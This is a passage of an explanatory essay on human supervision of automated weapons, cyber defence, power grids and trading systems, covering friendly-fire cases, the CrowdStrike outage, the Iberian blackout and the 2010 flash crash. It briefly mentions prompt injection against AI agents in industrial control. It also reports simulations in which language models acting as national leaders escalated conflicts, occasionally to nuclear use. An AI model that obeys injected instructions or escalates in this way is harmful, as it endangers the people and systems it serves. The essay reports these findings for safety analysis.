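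The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is much weaker evidence about automation. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said the cause was under investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter, although CENTCOM's wording suggests missile batteries on the ground. Unless investigators find otherwise, nobody should use this case to argue for or against automatic batteries.

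### How much does the person contribute?

A supervisor who approves every shot may be making real decisions or simply repeating the machine's. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the difference. Let Y be the machine's classification of a target and Z be whether the system fires. The person's share of the decision is

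share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result known in advance has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the system will fire, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. In the model, that remaining uncertainty comes from the human supervisor.

Suppose the machine labels half of all tracks hostile, and an officer follows the label 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the label is hostile. H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is 0.47 bits, so the officer's share is 47 per cent. An officer who follows the label 99 per cent of the time has a share of 8 per cent, and one who always follows it has a share of zero.

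Following the machine every time can be right. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli dairy whose control room receives an alert when a milk container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. Sometimes a sensor fails and reports that a full container is empty. This happens about once a month across 30 containers, each of which produces 4.8 correct alerts a day, so only about one alert in 3,900 is false.

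The operator can also remember when someone last filled the container, and judges its state correctly about 90 per cent of the time. But even when an alert arrives and the operator thinks there is milk inside, the chance of milk is only about 0.2 per cent. The operator can flush the container anyway or leave the control room for 15 minutes to look inside:

| Choice when the operator suspects a false alert | Cost if the choice is wrong | Chance it is wrong | Average cost |
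|---|---|---|---|
| Flush the container | 5,040 shekels | 0.2% | About 11 shekels |
| Go and check | 750 shekels | 99.8% | About 748 shekels |

The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's share of the responsibility is zero. Yet when the researchers described a false alert that had ruined a full container, the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held the operator fully responsible. The operator they asked thought someone in that position bore little responsibility. The researchers asked only one person in each job, so the answers don't show how common such blame is. The blame resembles the reprimand that the Army board recommended for Patriot's tactical director.

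The dairy's managers could give the operator a more useful job. To justify a check, the operator's information would have to be accurate about 99.8 per cent of the time. Memory is not that reliable, but a log of filling times might be. In the scenario, someone had filled the container half an hour before, and a full one normally lasts four hours. If the screen had shown this next to the alert, the operator would have had a strong reason to stop.

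### More involvement can make decisions worse

Douer and Meyer's measure does not reflect how good a person's contribution is. An officer who ignored the machine and decided at random whether to fire would have a share of 100 per cent. An experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) illustrates the danger.

The researchers asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors and decide from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and the overlap was larger for half of the students, which made their task harder. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified the item. Each student worked with both a weak aid, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. The researchers calculated the share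 an ideal decision-maker would have and compared it with what the students did.

| Student's task | Computer aid | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the strong aid contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They did worse than the aid would have done alone because they overrated their own judgement. People in Skitka's experiment made the opposite error and relied on the computer too much. Both errors can occur in the same crew, so telling everyone to trust the system more or less could help one operator and harm another.

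Applied to a weapon, Douer and Meyer's model gives the person a share below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at distinguishing targets from other objects. The share is close to zero once the machine is more than three times as good. They conclude that a rule requiring a person in the loop may put someone there who has little influence but takes the blame. This criticism is fair when the person has no better information than the machine, but weaker when the person has information the sensors don't provide, such as the return route of a friendly aircraft.

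The person may also need to intervene more when the machine's settings reflect priorities different from their own. With the same strong aid and the same hard task, Douer and Meyer calculate that the ideal share rises from 12 to 73 per cent if the aid's designer worried far more about missing defects. That aid would wrongly flag 65 per cent of good items. Its classifications would still be useful, but the inspector would have to overrule many of them. A crew therefore needs to know how serious the designers assumed a false alarm would be, as well as how accurate the software is.

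The model leaves out time pressure, which limits its use for machine-speed systems. It assumes that the person always manages to act, so it leaves out what happens when someone freezes and can give approving and vetoing the same score. Designers can best use the measure to check whether a supervisor has independent information and whether using it improves the result. If either answer is no, they should change the job before assigning it to anyone.

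### Modes between manual and automatic

Hawley mainly criticises Patriot's automatic mode for giving operators few chances to influence its decisions. One remedy is an intermediate mode in which software does some of the work and leaves a particular judgement to a person. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), in which Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments, provides reasonable evidence for this. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it left people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

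For Patriot, this suggests letting software track objects and calculate intercepts while, when there is time, an operator decides whether an aircraft is hostile. A large ballistic missile attack would still need automatic fire. The choice between automatic fire and an operator's decision should depend on the type of target, as it can on an Aegis ship, because a single switch would force the crew to accept the risks of one mode in both situations.

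The war in Ukraine has produced a different intermediate mode. On some attack drones, a person picks the target through the camera, and software then guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming may cut the radio link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, CSIS, 2025) reports that autonomous guidance can raise the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This supports the idea that people and software can usefully divide a task. However, the figure measures only hits on chosen targets, not how often the person chose badly or the software drifted onto something else.

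An intermediate mode can also cause accidents. The launcher standby mode used in 2003 was improvised during a war, and it failed because a command that sounded preparatory released a weapon. Designers can separate preparing from firing by giving a launcher a "ready" state in which it still needs permission to fire. Before an operator changes any setting, the display should show the full consequence, for example "Launcher 3 will fire at track 12 immediately."

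### Stopping a shot already on its way

Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. If an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target, a person may have most of that time to correct a mistaken launch. This is useful when waiting to fire would be too dangerous. It doesn't work for guns, because bullets can't be recalled, and aborting an interceptor aimed at a real missile may leave no time for a second shot.

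A chance to intervene is useful only if somebody takes it. Air Force Times reports that after the Gettysburg's first missile launch, pilots radioed the ship to stop shooting, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The ship fired its second missile within about a minute of the first. The Navy already has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident.

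A useful rule would let anyone on the watch use such a word to trigger a short hold on new shots at aircraft, without first proving that a mistake has happened. The hold could exclude tracks that are clearly ballistic missiles. A ten-second hold might last longer than the whole decision window against a fast, low missile, so the captain would have to restrict the rule to slower or more distant targets. Crews should practise with both correct and false warnings, because an enemy who learned the word could also use it.

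### Showing doubt on the screen

A display that gives only a label, such as "hostile", doesn't show how strong the evidence is. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested the effect of showing pilots how confident a computer was in its advice. In a flight simulator, the computer advised 30 instructor pilots how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the others could see its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their response when the advice was wrong.

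That result is encouraging, but confidence helps only if it matches how often the system is right. A model that is 99 per cent confident in a wrong answer will make its supervisor less careful. A number can also be hard to interpret in a hurry, so a designer might show three levels of confidence and briefly explain the reason for doubt.

The Gettysburg accident suggests a simpler and probably more important measure, displaying the condition of the equipment. The meaning of a missing friendly reply depends on whether the identification system works. In an invented example, there is one hostile aircraft for every 20 friendly ones before the system checks for a reply. Hostile aircraft fail to reply 99 per cent of the time. Friendly aircraft fail to reply 2 per cent of the time when the equipment works, but 60 per cent when it is faulty.

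| Identification equipment | Chance that an aircraft with no reply is hostile |
|---|---|
| Working | 71% |
| Faulty | 8% |

A crew that does not know about the fault would be nearly nine times too confident that the aircraft was hostile. The screen should therefore distinguish "no reply" from "unable to check" and show when the equipment last recognised an aircraft the crew knew to be friendly. The same distinction matters in a power control room, where a reading of zero could mean a line is dead or its sensor has failed.

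### Limiting the work

Supervisors cannot check properly if they have too much to watch. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets. Participants coped with 8 or 12 missiles but did worse with 16. They also did worse when they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

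If an officer needs 20 seconds to judge an unidentified aircraft, the 70 per cent limit allows about two a minute on average. But eight aircraft arriving together would take the officer 160 seconds to judge, far more than the 67 seconds available against a slow sea-skimming missile in the earlier example. The commander could divide the sky among several officers, though each would then know less about the whole situation. Someone would also have to check that two officers had not assigned the same aircraft different identities.

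Mackworth's results suggest that a light workload also causes problems. Rotating people every half-hour may help them stay alert, but each handover risks losing information about a faulty sensor or a returning aircraft. A short written list of such exceptions, read aloud at every change of watch, would address that risk more cheaply than new software. The list depends on people reporting faults, which did not happen on the Gettysburg.

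### Practising on hard cases

Hawley criticises Patriot training before 2003 for teaching crews to complete drills rather than question what they saw. He wants "tough cases" that expose trainees to unusual situations and teach them when to trust the system. For a Patriot crew, these could include a false track caused by interference, a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, and a real missile that looks like a false track. The real missile matters because a course with only false alarms would teach people to hesitate.

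Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested part of this idea in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. The researchers concluded that this training might not remove the risk. A small laboratory study also cannot show how long the benefit would last in a crew that then sees months of correct advice.

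Longer courses may not be enough either. In early 2023 about 65 Ukrainian soldiers learned to use Patriot at Fort Sill in Oklahoma in around ten weeks, and Ukrainian crews were shooting down Russian ballistic missiles that spring. Many of the trainees already had air defence experience, so this is evidence for the value of expertise as much as for a short course. It is also mainly evidence of skill at hitting real missiles. A crew can do that very well and still misidentify a friendly aircraft, as the US Army learned after its apparent success against Scuds.

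Instructors should therefore score missed threats and attacks on harmless aircraft separately. In an exercise with 50 simulated threats and 50 harmless aircraft, a crew that fires at everything gets half its decisions right because it stops every threat, but it also fires on every harmless aircraft. Exercises also need to include the people and ships that will work together in a real operation. The Gettysburg's crew had done joint training, but one official in the strike group complained that the training never allowed time to find out what did not work and try something else.

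### Supervising the settings

None of these measures helps a person judge a single shot by a close-in gun when the missile is six seconds away. The supervisor's realistic job is to keep the settings suitable for the situation. This gives them minutes instead of seconds, and it draws on things people may know before the machine does, such as a change of flight plan or a technician's report. The captain could agree in advance which changes require action:

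| What changes | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| The friend-or-foe system becomes unreliable | Requires approval for shots at aircraft, but keeps automatic fire for tracks that clearly move like ballistic missiles |
| Friendly aircraft are about to return | Closes their route to automatic fire and confirms when the last one has landed |
| A radar reports interference | Requires a second sensor to confirm new tracks, if there is time |
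| The ship reduces its radar coverage | Asks another ship to watch the gap and reviews any rule that relied on that coverage |
| Intelligence warns of a launch | Activates a tested set of rules before the missile arrives |
| The rule's time limit is about to expire | Decides again whether the threat still justifies it |

Supervisors of automated cyber defence can do much the same. An analyst may not be able to review every computer the software isolates, but can tell it about a planned update that would otherwise look like an attack. Grid engineers can check whether relay settings still suit the network after a power station closes.

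This job has less direct evidence behind it than the others. The experiments mostly measure how people judge individual cases, and the accidents show only that better supervision of the settings might have helped. For example, someone who had connected the order to ready the launchers with the automatic mode could have saved the F/A-18, and someone who knew about the identification fault could have changed how the Gettysburg's crew treated unknown aircraft.

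The job can also become a routine that nobody performs carefully. A supervisor who reviews the settings every half-hour makes 16 checks in an eight-hour watch, and on most days will find nothing wrong. Instructors can test how carefully supervisors check by occasionally planting a wrong setting during an exercise, with the weapon's firing circuit disconnected. If supervisors find only four out of ten planted errors, the commander should not count on them to catch errors in combat.

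## Containing wrong actions and chain reactions between automatic systems

If a supervisor misses a wrong setting, the system will act on it, so designers also have to limit the harm a wrong action can do before somebody notices. This is easiest in cyber defence, where people can undo many actions, for example by reconnecting a computer or restoring an account.

### One alert, three machines

Suppose a machine starts encrypting files very quickly at 2 a.m. This is typical of ransomware, malicious code that locks an organisation's data until the organisation pays a ransom, but a backup program can behave in much the same way. The security software estimates a 30 per cent chance of an attack. It can isolate the machine by blocking every network connection except the one the security team uses.

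The threshold formula from the section on settings also applies here, but the harm of a false alarm now depends on how long the isolation lasts. The table uses invented harm scores to compare an isolation that lasts ten hours with one that expires after 15 minutes.

| Machine | Harm of wrongly isolating it | Harm of a missed attack | Threshold, 10 hours | Threshold, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
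| Office laptop | 0.1 an hour | 100 | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Hospital server | 20 an hour | 300 | 40% | 1.6% |
| Plant controller | 1,000 at once | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

At 30 per cent, the software should isolate the laptop either way and leave the plant controller connected. It should isolate the hospital server only if the isolation is short. The calculation assumes that somebody checks the server within those 15 minutes. If nobody does, reconnecting it gives the attacker another chance, and extending the isolation leads to the ten-hour outage that the threshold ruled out. A hospital that can't keep an analyst on call could block only the server's internet connections and leave the wards connected.

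The plant controller is a small computer that runs pumps and valves. Cutting it off may leave the pumps running on old instructions while the operators can no longer see or adjust them. If the plant shuts down instead, restarting it could take days. An expiry time on the cutoff hardly helps, because most of the harm comes at the start. The software could take a smaller step, such as blocking new commands from the office network, and wake an engineer.

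An action is reversible only to the extent that its consequences can be undone. Reconnecting a hospital server takes a moment, but a patient may already have missed a dose of medicine.

Wrongly isolating one laptop is a nuisance, but a rule that mistakes a new backup program for ransomware could isolate 5,000 laptops in a minute. An attacker might also imitate an attack so that a hospital's own defences disconnect its computers. A limit of, say, 50 isolations an hour without approval would contain both problems, but a real infection could spread faster than the limit allows the system to isolate machines. An infection that doubles every ten minutes spreads from one machine to 64 in an hour and to more than 4,000 in two hours, so the system should call in a person as soon as it reaches the limit.

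The Cipher Brief asks what a human reviewer contributes in cases like these. Redoing the machine's analysis loses the speed that justified using the machine, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it adds little. If an action is reversible, the reviewer can check it after the machine has acted, but that doesn't work for the plant controller.

### The update that crashed eight million computers

On 19 July 2024, Falcon, a security program made by the American company CrowdStrike, did far more damage than most cyberattacks. Falcon watches computers for signs of intrusion and can block malicious software. CrowdStrike frequently sends it small files of detection rules to keep up with new methods of attack.

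CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests and early rules put a wildcard, which accepts any value, in field 21, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A separate program had checked the rule beforehand and passed it because the check was based on Falcon supplying 21 values.

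The faulty file was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file stopped it from reaching more machines but didn't repair those that already had it. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many of them crashed again at each restart, and staff had to delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon to be back online. A rollback plan therefore has to include a way to repair machines that can no longer receive instructions.

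These files could crash computers even though CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code. The company had stress-tested the new type of rule with one example, but it didn't run each later rule through the part of Falcon that would interpret it. Operators of other machine-speed systems could make the same mistake by testing new software thoroughly and then changing its settings with little checking.

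The company has since corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and started testing every new rule. It also releases rules in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to larger groups, and waits at each stage to see whether problems appear. Customers can choose where and when they receive the rules. This account comes from the company itself, but it is specific, and the company hired two outside firms to review the code.

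Staged release would probably have made the largest difference, because it limits the damage even from faults nobody has thought of. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one computer in 1,000 first, about 8,000 machines would have crashed instead of eight million. Three stages of an hour each would delay protection for the last group by three hours. A hospital might prefer to be in that group because a crash could endanger patients, but it would then be exposed to a new attack for longer. A navy has a similar choice with a new doctrine statement, which it could load on one ship before the rest of the fleet.

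### AI agents in industrial control

Companies are also considering AI for operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. Cyber agencies from the United States and six other countries published joint advice on this in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) defines AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions by itself. Some agents use language models, and others combine different machine-learning methods.

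The guidance sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Near the equipment, predictive models typically monitor for early signs of failure, and some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that can balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Language models and agents are mostly in the business network, where they may process data exported from the plant. The guidance describes typical practice and doesn't prohibit an agent from controlling a valve, but the reasons for keeping language models and agents away from the machinery are fairly clear. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same readings can produce different answers. An attacker can also hide instructions in the model's input text (prompt injection).

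CISA also warns about slower failures. A model may become less accurate after the plant changes its production process. False alarms can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns. People who rely on the AI may lose the skill to run the equipment without it. The guidance calls for human oversight, failsafe mechanisms and plans for incidents that involve AI. It also recommends error checks that keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds.

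For the 2 a.m. alert, this suggests letting an agent gather evidence about the plant controller and recommend a response, while a fixed program limits which commands can reach the equipment. The agent could isolate laptops by itself. However, limits on each command don't prevent several automatic systems from making things worse together, even when each stays within its own limits.

### How a chain reaction grows

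A chain reaction depends on how much further action each action causes. Suppose every megawatt of generation that disconnects from a grid causes, on average, r more megawatts to disconnect. If r is below 1, the total loss is

initial loss / (1 − r)

If each megawatt lost causes the loss of another r megawatts, an initial loss of 100 megawatts grows to 200 when r is 0.5 and to 1,000 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until something changes or there is nothing left to disconnect. A small change in conditions can therefore turn an ordinary fault into a collapse. Testing any single device won't reveal this risk, because r depends on how the devices affect each other.

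### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published the final official investigation in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

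Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a lightly loaded power line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltages rise when lines carry less power.

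Operators noticed power and voltage swinging back and forth between 12:03 and 12:08, and again between 12:19 and 12:22. They followed an agreed procedure, which included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. The swings stopped, but each line now carried less power, so voltages rose, though they were still within the permitted range at 12:32.

| Time | What happened | What acted |
|---|---|---|
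| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and small ones lost another 208 MW | Plant controls and, for some rooftop solar panels, overvoltage protection |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW | Overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW | Disconnections as voltage rose |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces lost 928 MW | More disconnections, some by overvoltage protection |
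| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic load shedding |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco opened | Underfrequency protection |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France opened | Protection against loss of synchronism |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected | Final separation and collapse |

These times come from the panel's briefing, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The final separation came only 27 seconds after the Granada trip and less than eight seconds after the first Badajoz trip.

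Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose and protection systems disconnected other plants. The Granada transformer tripped because the voltage was too high on the side away from the main 400-kilovolt grid. The main grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal range.

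Load shedding then made matters worse. As the frequency fell, it cut off customers whose equipment had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried even less power. Bialek describes how the voltage rose again and more generators tripped. The panel concluded that load shedding had worked as required but had been designed for a different kind of emergency.

Some devices did not work as designed during the blackout. Digital Substation, a trade site for grid engineers, reports that at least ten generator trips broke the applicable requirements. Some plants had set their overvoltage protection too low, or to trip instantly when it should have waited out a brief spike. Several conventional power stations also provided less voltage control than they should have. Few such stations were available, and a review by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found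 that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units that day than on any other recorded day in 2025. The blackout therefore resulted partly from interactions between compliant systems and partly from a failure to check the non-compliant ones.

Spain's rules also left almost no margin for error. They allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The limit elsewhere in Europe is generally 420, which would leave a margin of 15 or 20 kilovolts. High voltage didn't have to last long to do damage. gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, says Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for only 16 seconds. The European incident classification scale counts such a voltage as a violation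 only after 30 seconds.

Automatic control of shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, might have helped. Spanish operators switched the reactors by hand and could not connect them all in time. Only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some when voltages dipped during the swings. The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically.

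It also recommended that:

- renewable plants respond to voltage directly
- Spain adopt the 420-kilovolt limit
- grid operators check generators' protection settings, and investigate unexpected trips even on ordinary days
- small solar panels stay connected through brief voltage rises
- emergency plans cover fast voltage rises, and load shedding avoid disconnecting areas that are exporting solar power
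- grid companies and power producers hold joint drills

All of this is voluntary, and some of it was not new. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish operator had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which solar panels don't provide. This contradicts the claim by some commentators that a lack of inertia caused the blackout. Renewable plants can control voltage if rules require it, as Portugal's rules do. Portugal had no voltage problem of its own that day, but it was connected to Spain and collapsed too.

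The panel did not assign legal responsibility. Spain's regulator opened proceedings in April 2026 against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and several power companies. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica denied wrongdoing. ENTSO-E (2026) found that high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia on 18 May 2025, when every transformer between its two main transmission networks tripped.

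### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written with the American futures regulator, reports that major share indices, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

At 2.32 p.m. an investment fund's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion in total. Its target selling rate was 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The program finished in about 20 minutes. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites a press report that a sale of this size would usually take five hours.

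The fund's program treated high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-speed trading programs were buying contracts and quickly selling them to each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If trading rises from 10,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume raises its sales from 900 to 9,000 contracts a minute. The fund's program followed its instructions, and presumably most of the others did too.

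At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' view that a pause lets traders reconsider and programs reset. Five seconds gives a person little time to reconsider, so the benefit probably came mostly from interrupting the programs. One episode can't show how prices would have moved without the pause. The halt covered only the futures, so trading in individual shares was still disorderly afterwards.

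Regulators then tried halting individual shares for five minutes after a move of 10 per cent within five minutes. Moise (2023) reports that this rule stopped large companies' shares too often, that erroneous trades could trigger it, and that trading restarted badly. In 2013 a system called limit up-limit down began to replace it. The new system prevents trades outside a price band, so a bad order fails without necessarily stopping everyone else from trading.

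Separate halts stop trading across the whole American market when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent stops it until the next day. According to the SEC, the 7 per cent halt was triggered four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts increased trading, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped on balance, which is plausible, though four halts within ten days are a small sample.

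Exchanges have advantages that grids and armies lack. Trading can stop without causing physical damage, so a market has a reasonable safe state, and exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades. An exchange can also stop everyone at once, including traders who would rather continue, whereas nobody has that power over two hostile armed forces.

### Could there be a flash war?

Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which opposing automatic forces react to each other and escalate before leaders can respond. For example, a patrol drone might mistake an approaching aircraft for an attacker and fire. The other side's software might then attack the drone's control station, and so on.

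The multiplier r applies here too. Suppose one exchange takes 30 seconds and each response is 1.2 times as forceful as the last. After 20 exchanges, which take ten minutes, the responses are 38 times as forceful as at the start. If each response is instead 0.8 times as forceful as the last, they shrink to about 1 per cent of their initial force. Speed by itself doesn't make a conflict grow, but it leaves less time to stop one that is growing. With an hour between responses, the same 20 exchanges would take most of a day.

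Two Cold War incidents offer some evidence that people interrupt escalation. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American officials had already agreed to attack the missile site responsible if this happened, but President Kennedy held back, whereas a machine following that rule would have attacked. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These cases don't show that people are reliably cautious, since people also decided to shoot down the U-2.

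Wargames provide weaker evidence. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a game about a future crisis in Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Such a game can show how escalation could happen, but not how likely it is, because the designers invented the weapons and the players risked nothing.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which five language models played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But each turn represented a day, so the study tested the models' judgement and not the effect of speed. The models are also old by now, and no government is known to have given a language model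 this kind of authority.

There is no public record of two automatic forces fighting a war, or even a sizeable battle, without people deciding to continue. The rest of the flash-war story is conjecture, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Most machine-speed weapons in service shoot down incoming missiles or shells. Two ships with Phalanx guns in automatic mode can sail near each other for weeks without setting off a fight, because the guns fire only at objects that fly like missiles. In such cases r is close to zero. Forces also have to move and they run out of ammunition, unlike trading programs, which can make thousands of trades a second. Leaders have strong reasons to keep control of decisions that could start a war. Some historians, notably Geoffrey Blainey, doubt that wars start by accident at all.

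These objections are convincing against the idea of a full-scale war that begins and ends in minutes, but weaker against that of a smaller clash. If two countries send armed drones to the same disputed area, and each lets them fire at whatever threatens them, a mistake could destroy several aircraft and a crewed ship before anyone understands what happened. Leaders would then decide what to do next, but with sailors already dead and the public angry. The danger is greatest when systems may automatically attack the forces that launched a weapon as well as the weapon itself. Similarly, a cyber defence program that strikes back at the suspected source of an attack can provoke another country in a way that isolating its owner's computers can't. This is especially risky because the attacker may have routed the attack through an uninvolved hospital's computers.

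### What the remedies cost in speed

Designers can make a chain reaction less likely by lowering r or by giving people more time between steps. The two remedies delay different things.

| Remedy | What it slows down | Where it works poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Nothing until the system reaches the limit | Real attacks that exceed the limit |
| Deliberate delay | Every action, by the same amount | Missiles and electrical faults |
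| Staged release | New rules and software, by hours or days | Urgent fixes |
| Automatic halt | Everything, for seconds or minutes | Systems with no safe state |
| Diversity of design | Nothing during the event | Organisations that can't afford two designs |
| Agreements and hotlines | Sometimes a first shot, or the decision to retaliate | Exchanges that last seconds |

A rate limit is usually the least disruptive of these measures because it leaves ordinary operation alone. The fund's 9 per cent rule was a kind of rate limit, but it failed because the limit rose with trading volume. A fixed limit of, for example, 1,000 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over 75 minutes. On a ship, a limit on the number of automatic shots could stop a faulty rule from emptying the magazine, but it could also stop the defence in the middle of a real raid. The captain would have to set the limit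 in advance, based on the largest attack they expect, and would need a quick way to raise it.

Deliberate delay suits actions where a few minutes matter little, such as deleting a suspicious account that the software has already suspended. Varying the delay between devices can also keep them from all acting at once. If 100,000 rooftop solar systems disconnect as soon as they reach the same voltage, the grid loses them all together. With random delays of up to ten seconds, it loses about 10,000 a second, which gives other equipment some time to respond. The delays must be short enough not to damage the panels' electronics.

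An automatic halt needs a safe state to stop in and someone with authority over all the participants. Halting only part of a system can move the problem elsewhere, as when the futures exchange paused trading but share trading continued. The trigger must also fit the danger. In Spain and Portugal, load shedding responded to falling frequency when the main problem was voltage, so it worsened the chain reaction it was meant to stop. Engineers can look for such mismatches by simulating each safeguard in emergencies it wasn't designed for.

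Diversity limits the damage during an event without slowing the automatic response. If an organisation runs two security products on different groups of computers, a faulty update to one product would disable only one group. However, staff have to learn both products, and an attacker has two sets of flaws to search. Diversity can also be superficial. Spain's wind farms and solar plants used different technology, but many followed the same fixed rule for reactive power, so they pushed the voltage in the same direction.

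States can't impose a halt on each other, so they must agree on limits beforehand. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by pointing weapons at each other. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A hotline is too slow to stop drones from exchanging fire, but leaders could still use it to avoid answering an accident with a deliberate attack. An agreement about software is hard to verify because each side can change its code in secret.

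An agreement about distance is easier to check. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones at least 20 kilometres apart, each could monitor the gap by radar. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would need nearly seven minutes to cross it, long enough for an officer to call the other side before anything triggered either drone to fire. A fast missile would cross the same gap in seconds, so the agreement would also have to cover the weapons the drones carry.

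## Testing whether the system deserves trust

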